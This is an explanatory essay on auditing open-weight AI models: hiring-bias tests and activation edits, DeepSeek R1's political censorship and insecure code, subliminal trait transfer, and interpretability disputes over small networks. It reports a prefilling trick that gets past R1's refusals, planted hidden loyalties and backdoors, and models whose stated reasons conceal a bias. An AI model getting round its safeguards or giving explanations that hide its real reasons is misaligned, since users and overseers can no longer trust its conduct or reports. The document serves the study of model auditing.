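In all three cases, a program could recognise a failure without human judgement. It could check whether a model repeated a token, whether two versions of the same code gave the same output, or who won a game of Go. This let Wang and colleagues leave the search to an attacker with no built-in knowledge of the game. The investigators in AuditBench had no such automatic check, and people who look for political bias seldom have one.

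The right test seems to have mattered more than the number of people looking. Two researchers automated the search for glitch tokens, two brothers found most of the Gemma bugs described here, and a small team found a flaw in KataGo that its whole following had missed. These cases are only weak evidence, because they leave out flaws that no one has found.

Open access helped each group in a different way. Land and Bartolo needed to read the weights. The Hans needed code and files that they could run and correct. Wang and colleagues needed a copy of KataGo that they could play as often as they liked. They also benefited from KataGo's early networks, but most developers of open-weight models do not release theirs.

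A company can search its own closed program in the same way. Wang and colleagues report that, at about the same time, another team trained an attacker against a proprietary copy of AlphaZero, whose training method KataGo follows. The attacker won 90% of games when the program did not look ahead, and 65% when it searched with 800 visits per move. But players who learned the ring trick from the work on KataGo have also beaten FineArt, a closed program from the Chinese company Tencent, without access to its weights.

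## Hidden biases in released models

Unlike a loss at Go, a bias rarely shows in a single result. Suppose a model turns down a well-qualified job applicant. Nobody can tell from that one decision whether the cause was her name, something else in her application, or chance. A bias is a difference between averages, and it may appear only in some settings. The researchers who planted loyalties in AuditBench's models knew what an audit should find, but a reviewer of an ordinary release has to decide what to compare and what would count as fair.

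### A paired test

The usual method is to change one thing and keep everything else the same. Suppose a reviewer makes two copies of each of 200 job applications, one from Daniel Reed and one from Danielle Reed, and asks a model whether to interview each candidate:

| | Danielle invited | Danielle rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Daniel invited | 110 | 7 |
| Daniel rejected | 17 | 66 |

The model invites Danielle 127 times (63.5%) and Daniel 117 times (58.5%). The gap of five percentage points comes entirely from the 24 applications on which the model treated the two differently:

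gap = (17 − 7) ÷ 200 = 5%

If the name made no difference, each of those 24 would be like a coin toss. Twenty-four tosses split at least as unevenly as 17 to 7 about 6% of the time, so this is only weak evidence of bias. With 800 applications and the same proportions (68 to 28), the chance would be less than one in 10,000. Pairing makes the test much more sensitive. If 200 Daniels and 200 Danielles had submitted different applications, their qualifications would have varied too, and the reviewer would have needed about four times as many applications to measure the gap equally well.

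Some of the 17 may be accidents, like the seven that went the other way, so even with a convincing result a reviewer cannot identify a wrong decision the way they could identify a faulty line of code. The result also applies only to the prompt the reviewer used.

### Bias in hiring decisions

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, showed how much the prompt can matter. Karvonen works independently and Marks works for Anthropic, whose models were among those they tested. Earlier researchers had found that telling a model not to discriminate removed racial and gender bias from its hiring decisions. Karvonen and Marks took 111 real résumés of IT workers, varied the names and pronouns to suggest a Black or white man or woman, and asked models whether to interview each candidate. Every prompt included one of four warnings against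 discrimination, and they averaged the results over the four.

In this simple test, four open models (Mistral Small 24B and three of Google's Gemma models) had racial gaps of about two percentage points or less. The researchers then added details a real employer might include, such as the company's name, the job's location, and a description of the company's culture from Meta's careers page. Mistral's gap rose to 11 points in favour of Black candidates. Three closed models, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, had gaps of 6 to 9 points. When the researchers asked closed models to give reasons before deciding, the gap disappeared, but it returned when they added that the employer wanted only the top 10% of applicants. Testing only one of these prompts could easily have led someone to the wrong conclusion about the others.

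Whenever a gap appeared, it favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men. The researchers suspected that the passages about diversity in Meta's text caused the gap, but removing them left a gap of similar size. The prompts told the models not to discriminate, and one warning explicitly ruled out favouring historically disadvantaged groups. The gap therefore went against the instructions, even though some people might defend it as a correction for discrimination elsewhere. People who look for bias often lack a standard to judge it by, but here the reviewers could use the instructions.

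The models' stated reasons did not reveal the bias. The researchers checked 63 résumés for which Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed with the candidate's apparent race or gender, and none of the explanations mentioned either. In one pair, the model recommended Tamika Williams because her skills from government work would transfer to a private company. It rejected Todd Baker, who had the same résumé, partly because most of his experience was in government.

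### Editing the directions for race and gender

Karvonen and Marks found all of this by prompting. They needed the weights to fix it. At each layer, they averaged a model's activations over texts about white people and over texts about Black people, and used the difference between the averages as the model's direction for race. They found a direction for gender in the same way. Then, as the model ran, they moved every activation to the midpoint between the two groups:

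new activation = old activation − (position along *u* − midpoint) × *u*

Here *u* is the direction, scaled to length 1. Suppose texts about one group average 3 along this direction and texts about the other average 7, so the midpoint is 5. An activation at 6.2 moves down by 1.2, one at 3.5 moves up by 1.5, and both end at 5. Anything the model represents at right angles to this direction, which ideally includes the candidate's qualifications, stays the same.

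The edit reduced the gaps in the open models to below 2.5 points in every test, and usually to below 1. The researchers had found the directions using short made-up scenarios rather than résumés, so they had not fitted the edit to the tests.

The edit also helped explain a bias in another test, where the only hint of race was membership of a university's alumni network. Models favoured candidates from Howard and Morehouse, which are historically Black, over those from Georgetown and Emory. The edit, which the researchers had built from other signs of race, greatly reduced this gap too, so the models had probably inferred the candidates' race rather than just responding to the universities' prestige or location. This check required access to the models' activations.

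The repair had side effects. Scores on a broad test of knowledge fell by between 0.1 and 3.7 points. In the realistic setting, the share of candidates that Gemma-3 12B accepted rose from 53.5% to 67.0%. Karvonen and Marks attribute such changes mainly to the correction of bias, but the edit must also have made this model more likely to accept candidates in general. The largest gap they report in their averaged results is 12 points, and closing it by raising the less favoured half of the candidates would raise the overall rate by only 6 points. Doing the same for gender would add at most another 6, which still falls short of the 13.5-point rise.

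Karvonen and Marks also tried to predict from a model's internals whether it would become biased. Using sparse autoencoders, they found some sign that models had larger gaps in realistic tests when more race and gender features affected their decisions in simple ones. But they had few models and many ways to analyse them, and they got inconsistent results when they tried to predict which warnings would fail. Their study is good evidence that white-box access helps people repair a bias they already know about, but much weaker evidence that it helps them find one, because whoever makes the edit must first choose race or gender as the thing to neutralise. The study also covered only two racial groups, two genders and one line of work.

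### Political refusals in DeepSeek's models

DeepSeek released the weights of its reasoning model R1 in January 2025, and users soon noticed that it avoided subjects the Chinese government considers sensitive. Over the next ten months, academics, an American government agency and a security company examined it for different reasons. They all ran the released models outside DeepSeek's app, where the company could have added filters. None of them examined the weights to find the cause.

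Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025), in *R1dacted*, looked for questions that R1 censored but other models would answer. The team included a member of GFW Report, which studies Chinese internet censorship, and received funding from the US National Science Foundation and the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA. They took topics from an archive of articles deleted from the Chinese internet, collected questions from Reddit, Twitter and GPT-4o, and dropped any that at least one of three American models treated as unsafe. Of the rest, they kept the 10,030 that R1 censored. In 97% of these cases, R1 skipped its usual reasoning and gave a stock answer favourable to China, and in the others it refused.

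The researchers kept only questions that R1 had censored, so these figures do not measure how often it censors. To measure that, they generated 30 new questions on each of 96 sensitive topics, and R1 censored all 30 on 66 of the topics. The selection may also make other models look more open than they are. DeepSeek's general model V3 censored 13% of the 10,030 questions, and Alibaba's QwQ-32B clearly refused only 13 of them, but questions chosen because QwQ refused them might have produced a different ranking.

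R1's censorship varied with the language and type of request. It censored 81% of the questions in Korean and 61% in Farsi, but the researchers saw no censorship when they asked it to summarise or translate articles on sensitive subjects. They could also get around the censorship by starting R1's reasoning with the words "Okay, the user is asking", repeated if necessary. R1 then fully answered 98% of the questions, so it had information that it normally withheld. This technique is a form of prefilling, which a company's chat service can block.

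The American company Perplexity used the weights to retrain R1 on 40,000 prompts about censored topics. The new model, R1-1776, censored none of Naseh's questions, but the retraining may have made it less accurate. Two OpenAI models compared its answers to 600 of the questions with those the researchers had managed to get from the original R1, and rated the original's answers more accurate in 58% and 63% of cases. In one answer, R1-1776 wrongly described the dissident Qin Yongmin as a student leader in the 1989 Tiananmen protests.

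### Whose narratives reviewers test for

In September 2025, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, published an evaluation comparing three DeepSeek models with four American ones on performance, cost, security and politics. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading Communist Party narratives as the American models did. The rates were fairly low. Ticong (2025), in *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, gives 5% for DeepSeek's V3.1 in English and 12% in Chinese, against 2% to 3% for the American models.

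CAISI was carrying out President Trump's AI Action Plan, under which it was to look for malign foreign influence in "adversary" AI systems. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented the report as clear evidence that "American AI dominates". CAISI's measurements may still be right, but it counted only Chinese narratives in its political test, so the test could not have detected a slant towards the American government.

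Reviewers have also found political faults in American models. *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’ finds that AI models can’t hallucinate* (Osmonbekov, 2026) describes a test in which the Oversight Board, a body that Meta created, asked ten models, most of them American, for criticism of various governments. On average, the models refused 34% of requests about countries that restrict political speech and 14% of requests about freer ones. Claude Sonnet 4 refused all five requests for a protest flyer about Xi Jinping and wrote all five about Donald Trump. CSIS, a Washington think tank, tested DeepSeek-V3 on foreign policy and reported in *Hawkish AI?* that the model tended to recommend escalation.

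A model's bias can also depend on the language of the questions. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* reports that the Chinese model agreed with about 26% of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points in Chinese but only 7% in English. StopFake describes an audit in which DeepSeek answered questions about the war in Ukraine mostly accurately in English and Ukrainian, but endorsed Kremlin claims in several of its Russian answers. Reviewers who tested only in English would have missed much of this bias.

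Testers who use a company's chatbot may also miss differences between languages. In *Controlling information in the age of AI*, three Chinese chatbots gave almost the same refusals and official answers in English, French, Japanese and Mandarin. Naseh and colleagues found more variation between languages, and filters on the chatbot services could explain the difference. Naseh's team also found that QwQ was much more heavily censored on its official website than when they ran it on their own computers. Without public weights, outsiders would have trouble separating the model's behaviour from the filter's.

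### Political words and insecure code

In *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), the American security company CrowdStrike looked for political effects in nonpolitical work. Its researchers gave 50 programming tasks to R1 and varied who the code was for, such as a cybersecurity company based in Taiwan. They ran each task five times with each of 121 versions of the system prompt, and used another language model to judge whether the code was secure.

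Without such details in the prompt, 19% of R1's code was insecure. This rose to 27.2% when the system prompt said that the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet. The increase is 43%, or about eight percentage points, though CrowdStrike describes it as almost 50%. Mentions of Uyghurs and of Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China, also led to significantly less secure code. R1 refused 45% of requests to write code for Falun Gong, sometimes after planning the whole program in its reasoning, while Western models almost always complied.

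The refusals are strong evidence of political training, but the insecure code is harder to interpret. CrowdStrike sells protection against such threats, so it benefits from attention to them. The Tibet figure also appears to be about the largest effect among 120 altered prompts, and the largest of many noisy measurements usually exaggerates the true effect. Political words in R1's answers may also have affected the language model that judged the code. A person checked its verdicts on 85 responses and found it 91% accurate, but 85 is too few to show whether it was equally accurate for every group.

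R1 may also be sensitive to unusual wording of any kind. The Jane Street entrant who tested a model based on DeepSeek-V3 found that the system prompt "Hello." was enough to make it write an insecure password check. CrowdStrike tried one harmless comparison, a website for a football fan club, and found milder flaws than in a website for Uyghurs. A better control would be dozens of equally unusual but nonpolitical clients, such as a beekeepers' association in Paraguay.

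CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek deliberately trained R1 to write insecure code. It suggests that training on the party's values may have given words such as "Uyghurs" bad associations, which then affected the code. But CrowdStrike found the same pattern, often more extreme, in a smaller model that DeepSeek had made by training a version of Llama on R1's answers, and Naseh and colleagues found that this smaller model censored only 0.15% of the questions that R1 had censored. These results make CrowdStrike's explanation less convincing. A model can write insecure code without censoring answers, but if political training caused both behaviors in R1, it is odd that only the insecure code was passed on. Testing both models on the same tasks, with a wider choice of clients, could help settle this, and anyone with enough computing power could do it because the weights are public.

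### Tracing a bias to the training data

A model may also pick up a political slant from its training text, without any decision by its developer. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) searched the Chinese part of CulturaX, an open collection of training text, for long passages that matched news scripted or promoted by the Chinese state. They found matches in 3.1 million documents, 1.64% of the total. Among documents that mentioned particular political leaders and institutions, the share reached 24%.

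To test the effect of such text, they trained Meta's Llama 2 13B further on different kinds of Chinese text. After only 6,400 state-scripted articles, its answers in Chinese were more favourable to China's government than the original model's almost 80% of the time. Other state-controlled news on the same subjects and dates had a weaker effect, as did ordinary Chinese web text. Closed American models show a similar slant. According to Osmonbekov, Claude Opus's answers were more favourable in Chinese than in English 88% of the time, and GPT-4o's 84% of the time.

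Some of DeepSeek's slant could therefore have come from the Chinese internet, but this doesn't easily explain why R1 skips its reasoning on sensitive questions. V3, which contributed to R1's training, answered most of the same questions normally, so DeepSeek probably introduced this behavior in later training. Doing so would not have required much text. When Naseh and colleagues added 30 censored answers about Taiwan to 1,000 ordinary training examples, a small Qwen model censored 191 of 200 new questions about Taiwan. Its scores in mathematics and science hardly changed, so the usual tests of ability would not have revealed the censorship.

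DeepSeek has not published R1's training data, so outsiders can't search it for such examples and have only the company's descriptions. Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report* quotes DeepSeek's statement that some of the web pages it collected contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. The report also notes that DeepSeek did not make clear which text it had collected itself and which came from existing datasets.

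Olmo's training data is public, so reviewers can look for the source of a bias directly. Waight and colleagues had to infer what closed models were trained on by giving them the first half of distinctive state-media phrases and counting how often the models completed them, which was 3% to 10% of the time. With Olmo, a reviewer could search the training text for the phrases, count them, and see which websites they came from. To show that the phrases caused the bias, the reviewer would have to train the model again without them, which Olmo's published code makes possible but which takes far more computing than a search.

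A search can also miss the source of a bias. Only 12% of the documents that Waight and colleagues matched came from known government or news sites, so a reviewer who checked only those sites would have missed most of them. The text that causes a bias also need not mention its subject. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud and colleagues (2025) instructed a language model to love owls and had it write lists of numbers. They discarded any output that was not a plain list, then trained a copy of the original model on the rest. When asked for its favourite animal, the copy chose the owl more than 60% of the time, up from 12% before the training.

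Someone who read all of those lists would have found only numbers. The preference generally did not pass between models built from different base models, so the lists probably contained no message that a careful reader could have decoded. For the same reason, DeepSeek's models are unlikely to have picked up hidden traits this way from web pages written by OpenAI's models, though they could have learned opinions stated openly there. To assess this risk, a reviewer needs to know which model wrote the training text and what that model was like. Publishing the text alone does not provide that information.

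## When researchers read the same network differently

Entrants in Jane Street's contest interpreted the same weights in incompatible ways, but they were working under a deadline on a very large model. Specialists have also disagreed about networks so small that they could test every possible input. Two interpretations may differ because the networks work differently, because both describe one network equally well, or because one of them is wrong. Researchers have sometimes taken years to work out which.

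### Adding on a clock face

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues studied a small transformer, the type of network behind language models, that had learned to add modulo 113. For example, 100 + 20 gives 7, the remainder when 120 is divided by 113. They concluded that the network adds by rotation, like the hour hand of a clock. If a meeting starts at 10 and lasts three hours, the hour hand goes from 300° to 390°, which is the same as 30°, or 1 o'clock.

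On their account, the network stores each number *a* as a point on a circle with coordinates cos(*wa*) and sin(*wa*), where *w* is 2π*k*/113 for some whole number *k*. It combines the points for *a* and *b* with identities taught in school, such as

cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = cos(*wa*) cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*) sin(*wb*)

It then gives each possible answer *c* the score cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)), which reaches its maximum of 1 when *c* is right.

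With only one circle, the right answer would be barely ahead. For 100 + 20, the circle with *k* = 14 gives the right answer, 7, a score of 1 and the wrong answer 15 a score of 0.998. The network adds up the scores from five circles, with *k* = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five count equally, 7 scores 5 and 15 scores only about 1.4.

The formula accounted for 95% of the variation in the network's scores. Nanda and colleagues also tested the formula by deleting parts of those scores. Deleting any of the five frequencies made the network perform much worse, while deleting everything else cut its loss (the measure of error that training reduces) by 70%.

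### A second method

*The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) calls this method the Clock and reports that similar networks sometimes use another, the Pizza. In the Pizza method, the network averages the two points, which gives a point inside the circle. On a clock face, the midpoint of 10 and 3 lies in the direction the hour hand points at 12:30, and the midpoint of 6 and 7 lies in the opposite direction, at 6:30. Both pairs add up to 1 on a clock, and both midpoints lie on the same line through the centre. Each answer has its own line, so the network can find the answer by identifying the line the midpoint is on.

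This fails for numbers opposite each other. The midpoint of 3 and 9 is the centre of the clock, and so is the midpoint of 1 and 7, although the answers are 12 and 8. The Pizza score includes a factor for this:

score = |cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2)| × cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*))

The first factor falls to zero as the two numbers approach opposite sides of the circle. The Clock score lacks this factor, so the methods differ in when a network would be confident.

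Zhong and colleagues trained networks to add modulo 59. In one, they made the attention mechanism always weight both inputs equally. The Pizza formula explained 99% of the variation in this network's scores, and the Clock formula about 75%. When they restricted the network to one of its circles, it got 33% of sums right and failed on pairs of numbers that were particular distances apart. With three circles, it got 91% right. A reviewer who knew that a network used the Pizza method would know which sums to try first, while one who assumed the Clock would have no reason to start with those.

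A network with ordinary attention matched the Clock's predictions better. Zhong and colleagues could move networks from one method to the other by adjusting the strength of attention. They also found many networks that fitted neither method. Only about a third of the one-layer transformers that solved the task passed a strict test for storing numbers on circles.

### The replies of 2025

Two years later, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues argued in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) that the Clock and the Pizza are versions of one method. They compared it to the Chinese Remainder Theorem, an old result about identifying a number from its remainders. If a number below 91 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7, it must be 3, 10, 17 or one of ten others. If it also leaves 10 when divided by 13, only 10 is possible. In the same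 way, each frequency in a network favours a set of possible answers, and only the right answer is in every set. The sets are approximate because most frequencies do not divide the modulus exactly.

This reading predicts that the number of frequencies a network needs should grow only with the logarithm of the modulus. The researchers found this pattern in networks of several designs. But the description is general enough that both the Clock and the Pizza could be ways of carrying it out, so at this stage the researchers could all be right.

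Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, downloaded networks that Zhong and colleagues had published as examples of the Clock and Pizza methods. They examined the values entering the first layer of neurons, studying all the neurons of one frequency together. In both networks, these values formed a filled disc, as the Pizza method would produce, rather than only the circle's edge, as the Clock would. The neurons in both also responded most strongly when the two inputs were close together, which Zhong and colleagues had treated as the mark of the Pizza. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues concluded that the Clock is possible in theory but does not arise naturally.

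The two readings of this published file directly conflict, and the newer one has better evidence about the values it concerns. Zhong and colleagues had inferred the Clock mainly from the network's scores and how they changed with the network's inputs, while their critics looked at the values themselves. Nanda and colleagues' main finding can still be correct, because they found the cosine of the sum in the neurons' outputs, and the disc is in the neurons' inputs.

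The two types of network do differ in some respects, however. Zhong and colleagues used a scale from 0 to 1, where a low value means that confidence depends heavily on the distance between the inputs. Their Pizza example scored 0.17 and their Clock example 0.85. This difference remains even if the networks share a shape in one layer, so a reviewer looking for weak inputs should still treat them as different networks. The two replies share their lead authors, so they do not independently confirm each other.

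### Two accounts of shuffling five cards

A similar dispute arose over networks that combine shuffles. Each network receives two of the 120 possible shuffles of five cards and has to output the single shuffle that has the same effect as doing one after the other. Mathematicians call a set of operations that combine like this a *group*.

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda proposed in *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) that the network multiplies matrices, which are tables of numbers. Any shuffle can be written as a five-by-five table of ones and zeros that records where each card goes, and multiplying two tables gives the table for the combined shuffle. To check a possible answer, one multiplies the result by the table that undoes that answer and adds up the diagonal. The sum is the number of cards back where they started, which is 5 only if the answer is right. The networks most often learned a four-by-four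 version of the table, whose diagonal always adds up to one less, along with a simpler check on whether a shuffle is odd or even.

In the network Chughtai and colleagues studied most closely, these two patterns explained 85% of the variation in the scores. Deleting the part of the activations that matched the product of the four-by-four tables ruined the network's performance, while deleting the parts that matched only one input or the other made no difference. Fifty networks that differed only in their random starting weights learned different selections of tables. The researchers concluded that such networks share a general method but not the details, so analyzing one is not enough to understand the others.

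Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, used the same design and task but found no evidence that the networks multiply matrices, except in the trivial case of odd and even. They proposed that neurons check facts about individual cards, such as whether the combined shuffle takes card 1 to place 5. Suppose a neuron assigns the numbers 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4 to the five places. It takes the number for the place where the first shuffle puts card 1, then subtracts the number for the place whose card the second shuffle moves to place 5. If both are place 2, card 1 ends in place 5 and the result is 2 − 2 = 0. If the places differ, the result is not 0. There are 25 such facts, and together they identify every shuffle. The shuffles for which one of these facts holds form a *coset*, which gives the account its name.

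Much of the same evidence fits both accounts. The diagonal in the matrix account counts the cards that the combined shuffle and the possible answer send to the same place. A network that checked the cards one at a time and counted the matches would produce the same pattern of scores without multiplying any matrices. The accounts differ about the steps in between, and Stander and colleagues tested those by altering 128 trained networks:

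| Change to the networks | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 99.99% |
| Swap the stored numbers for first and second shuffles | 1% |
| Reverse the sign of the numbers for one of the two | 0% |
| Reverse the sign of both | 100% |
| Let neurons output the size of a negative number instead of 0 | 100% |

The last change provides the strongest evidence for the coset account. These neurons normally turn every negative number into 0, so a mismatch that gives −4 looks the same as a match. If the coset account is right, keeping the size of the number should help, and it did: the networks' loss fell to a tiny fraction of its previous value. Stander and colleagues pointed out that the matrix account gives no reason to expect this improvement.

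### Turning an explanation into a guarantee

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, judged both accounts incomplete. Chughtai and colleagues had not explained how the neurons multiply matrices. Stander and colleagues had explained why a match gives 0, but many choices of numbers give 0 for a match, and some of them would make a network perform badly.

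Wu and colleagues found a structure that both teams had missed. The neurons use a small set of points, and every shuffle only rearranges the points within that set. For the most common table, the set consists of five evenly spaced points in four dimensions, and the network needs at least one neuron for each of the 25 ordered pairs of points. This explains why the networks in the first paper learned one type of four-by-four table much more often than another. The rarer type needs a set of at least ten points, and therefore at least 100 neurons. Both teams' observations about individual neurons follow from the new account.

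To test it, they wrote a program that turns an explanation into a guaranteed minimum accuracy. The program builds an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly, then calculates how far the real network's scores could be from the ideal ones. For each pair of inputs, it compares two numbers:

- the margin, which is how far the right answer's score is ahead of the best wrong answer's in the idealised network
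- the error, which is the most that the real network could fall short of that margin

If the margin is 3 and the error is at most 2, the real network must give the right answer. If the error could be 4, the real network might give a wrong answer, so the program counts the pair as a failure. The guaranteed accuracy is the share of pairs for which the margin is larger than the largest possible error. An explanation that leaves out something important makes the possible error large and the guarantee weak.

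Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks on the five-card task. All were almost perfectly accurate, which anyone could check by running them on the 14,400 pairs. A program based on the coset account guaranteed 0% accuracy for every network. The program based on the new account guaranteed nearly 100% for about half and 0% for most of the rest. When the researchers examined the failures, they found that 45 of the 100 networks departed from their explanation in one of two identifiable ways. The networks that departed in one of these ways also had larger weights and higher loss, so they seem to have settled on a worse solution.

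The zeros for the coset account are weaker evidence against it than they seem. Someone had to translate the informal explanation into a program, and its critics did so. They acknowledged that they may have made some assumptions more pessimistic than necessary, and that a poor guarantee is not strong evidence against an explanation. A good guarantee is strong evidence for an explanation because it covers every input, so it can't result from a lucky choice of tests. By that standard, the new account is well supported for about half of these networks.

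### How labels changed the reading of Othello-GPT

Researchers sometimes disagree about a network because they look for the same thing under different names. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li and colleagues (2022) trained a transformer called Othello-GPT on lists of moves from the game Othello. Players place black and white discs on a board of 64 squares, and a move can turn over the opponent's discs. The network learned to predict legal moves without ever being shown a board. The researchers wanted to know whether it kept track of the board internally.

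Li and colleagues used probes to look for the board in the activations. A linear probe only multiplies the activations by fixed numbers and adds up the results. Linear probes trained to classify each square as black, white or empty did badly. A nonlinear probe, itself a small neural network, recovered the board well. When the researchers used it to edit the activations as if a disc had changed colour, the network's predictions changed to match the new board. They concluded that the network represented the board nonlinearly.

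*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) labelled each disc by whether it belonged to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("theirs"), instead of by colour. A linear probe was enough to recover these labels. The network predicts moves for both players in turn, and the rules are the same for both, so ownership is more useful than colour for predicting moves.

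The lamp network helps explain why the label mattered so much. Let *m* be 1 if a disc is mine and 0 if it is theirs, and let *t* be 1 if Black is about to move and 0 if White is. The disc is black when *m* and *t* are equal, which is the opposite of the lamp rule. A linear probe for black would have to give a high total when both are 1 and when both are 0, and a low total in the two mixed cases. That is impossible, because the totals for the two equal cases always have the same sum as the totals for the two mixed cases. A nonlinear probe can compute the lamp rule itself, so it can work out a disc's colour from whose disc it is and whose turn it is.

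Li and colleagues correctly concluded that the network tracks the board. But a reviewer who had tried only linear probes for colour could have reported that the network had no usable representation of the board, and ten more reviewers using the same labels would have agreed.

*The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) describes a similar case in networks that multiply modulo a prime number. Earlier researchers had looked for waves in the weights with the numbers in their usual order, found nearly every frequency, and concluded that multiplication uses a messier method than addition. Putting the numbers in an order suited to multiplication made the pattern simple. Modulo 7, for example, the powers of 3 run 1, 3, 2, 6, 4, 5 and then repeat. If those six numbers are placed around a clock in that order, starting at position 0, then 2 is at position 2 and 6 is at position 3. Adding the positions gives position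 5, which holds the number 5, and 2 × 6 is 5 modulo 7. The network turns multiplication into addition in this way, and its method had looked messy because the earlier researchers kept the numbers in their usual order.

### Whether explanations are unique

In these cases people chose the labels. Sparse autoencoders find their own by splitting activations into many parts called *features*, but these features can differ between training runs. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained several autoencoders on the same activations and changed only the random seed, which sets the starting weights. In one test on Llama 3 8B, autoencoders with about 131,000 features each shared only 30% of them across seeds. An older type of autoencoder gave more stable results than the popular newer one.

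Two different lists of features can both be useful, just as a position on a map can be given by how far north and east it is, or by how far northeast and northwest. Paulo and Belrose recommend treating the features as one practical way to divide up the activations, rather than as a complete list of what the model uses. A reviewer who finds no feature for deception in one autoencoder has therefore learned little about whether the model can deceive. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run a simple check by training a second autoencoder with a new seed.

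Méloux and colleagues (2025) asked in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* whether the usual standards for a good explanation single out one explanation. They trained networks on logical rules like the one for the lamp, and kept them small enough to list every candidate explanation. Different parts of one network could each reproduce its whole behaviour, and a single part could have several interpretations. Several algorithms also passed the standard test of intervening on the activations. Larger networks might allow fewer alternatives, but nobody can list all their candidate explanations to check.

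### Which disagreements help to find flaws

When networks really do work differently, finding no flaws in one is little evidence that the next has none. People who download an open model all get the same weights, so this matters mainly when a developer releases a new version, or when reviewers assume that a result from one company's model applies to another's.

Equivalent descriptions of one network make the same predictions, so tests can't distinguish them, but one may make a flaw much easier to see. The correct lamp network can be described as counting the switches that are up and subtracting 2 if both are, or as checking whether at least one switch is up and then cancelling the result if both are. In the faulty copy, the last weight is −1 and the output is *h*₁ − *h*₂, which is 1 whenever at least one switch is up. The cancelling step is plainly missing to a reader using the second description,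 but a reader using the first has to notice that a 2 has become a 1, which is easier to overlook. For the same reason, it is better under the formulas for varied reviewers to add a reader who uses different labels.

If two readings contradict each other, reviewers should look for a change to the network whose effects the readings predict differently, as Stander and colleagues did. Interventions like this are better at ruling out a reading than at confirming one. For example, when Wu and colleagues repeated Stander's interventions on a network that the coset account could not fit, the results went in the same direction as before.

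A reviewer can misread the lamp network in this way too. Suppose the lamp turns on whenever the output is above one half. *h*₁ is 2 when both switches are up, but a reviewer believes it is 1 whenever at least one switch is up and 0 otherwise. To test this belief, the reviewer replaces *h*₁ with the supposed value. With both switches up, the output changes from 0 to 1 − 2 = −1, but the lamp stays off, as it should. The replacement changes nothing in the other cases, so the wrong reading passes the test on every input.

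Rare flaws are a harder problem, because most tests of an explanation measure average performance. If someone trained a five-card network to give a wrong answer for one secret pair of shuffles, its accuracy would fall by only 0.007 percentage points. An explanation that accounted for 95% of the variation in the network's scores could easily miss this backdoor. Only a guarantee of 100% accuracy would rule it out, since a guarantee of 99% leaves up to 144 pairs unproven.

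Wu and colleagues obtained guarantees close to that for many of their networks, but nobody needed a proof because checking every pair took only about two seconds. Proofs would be most valuable for language models, but they would require a far more complete explanation of these models than anyone has produced, and a definition of the right answer to every prompt.
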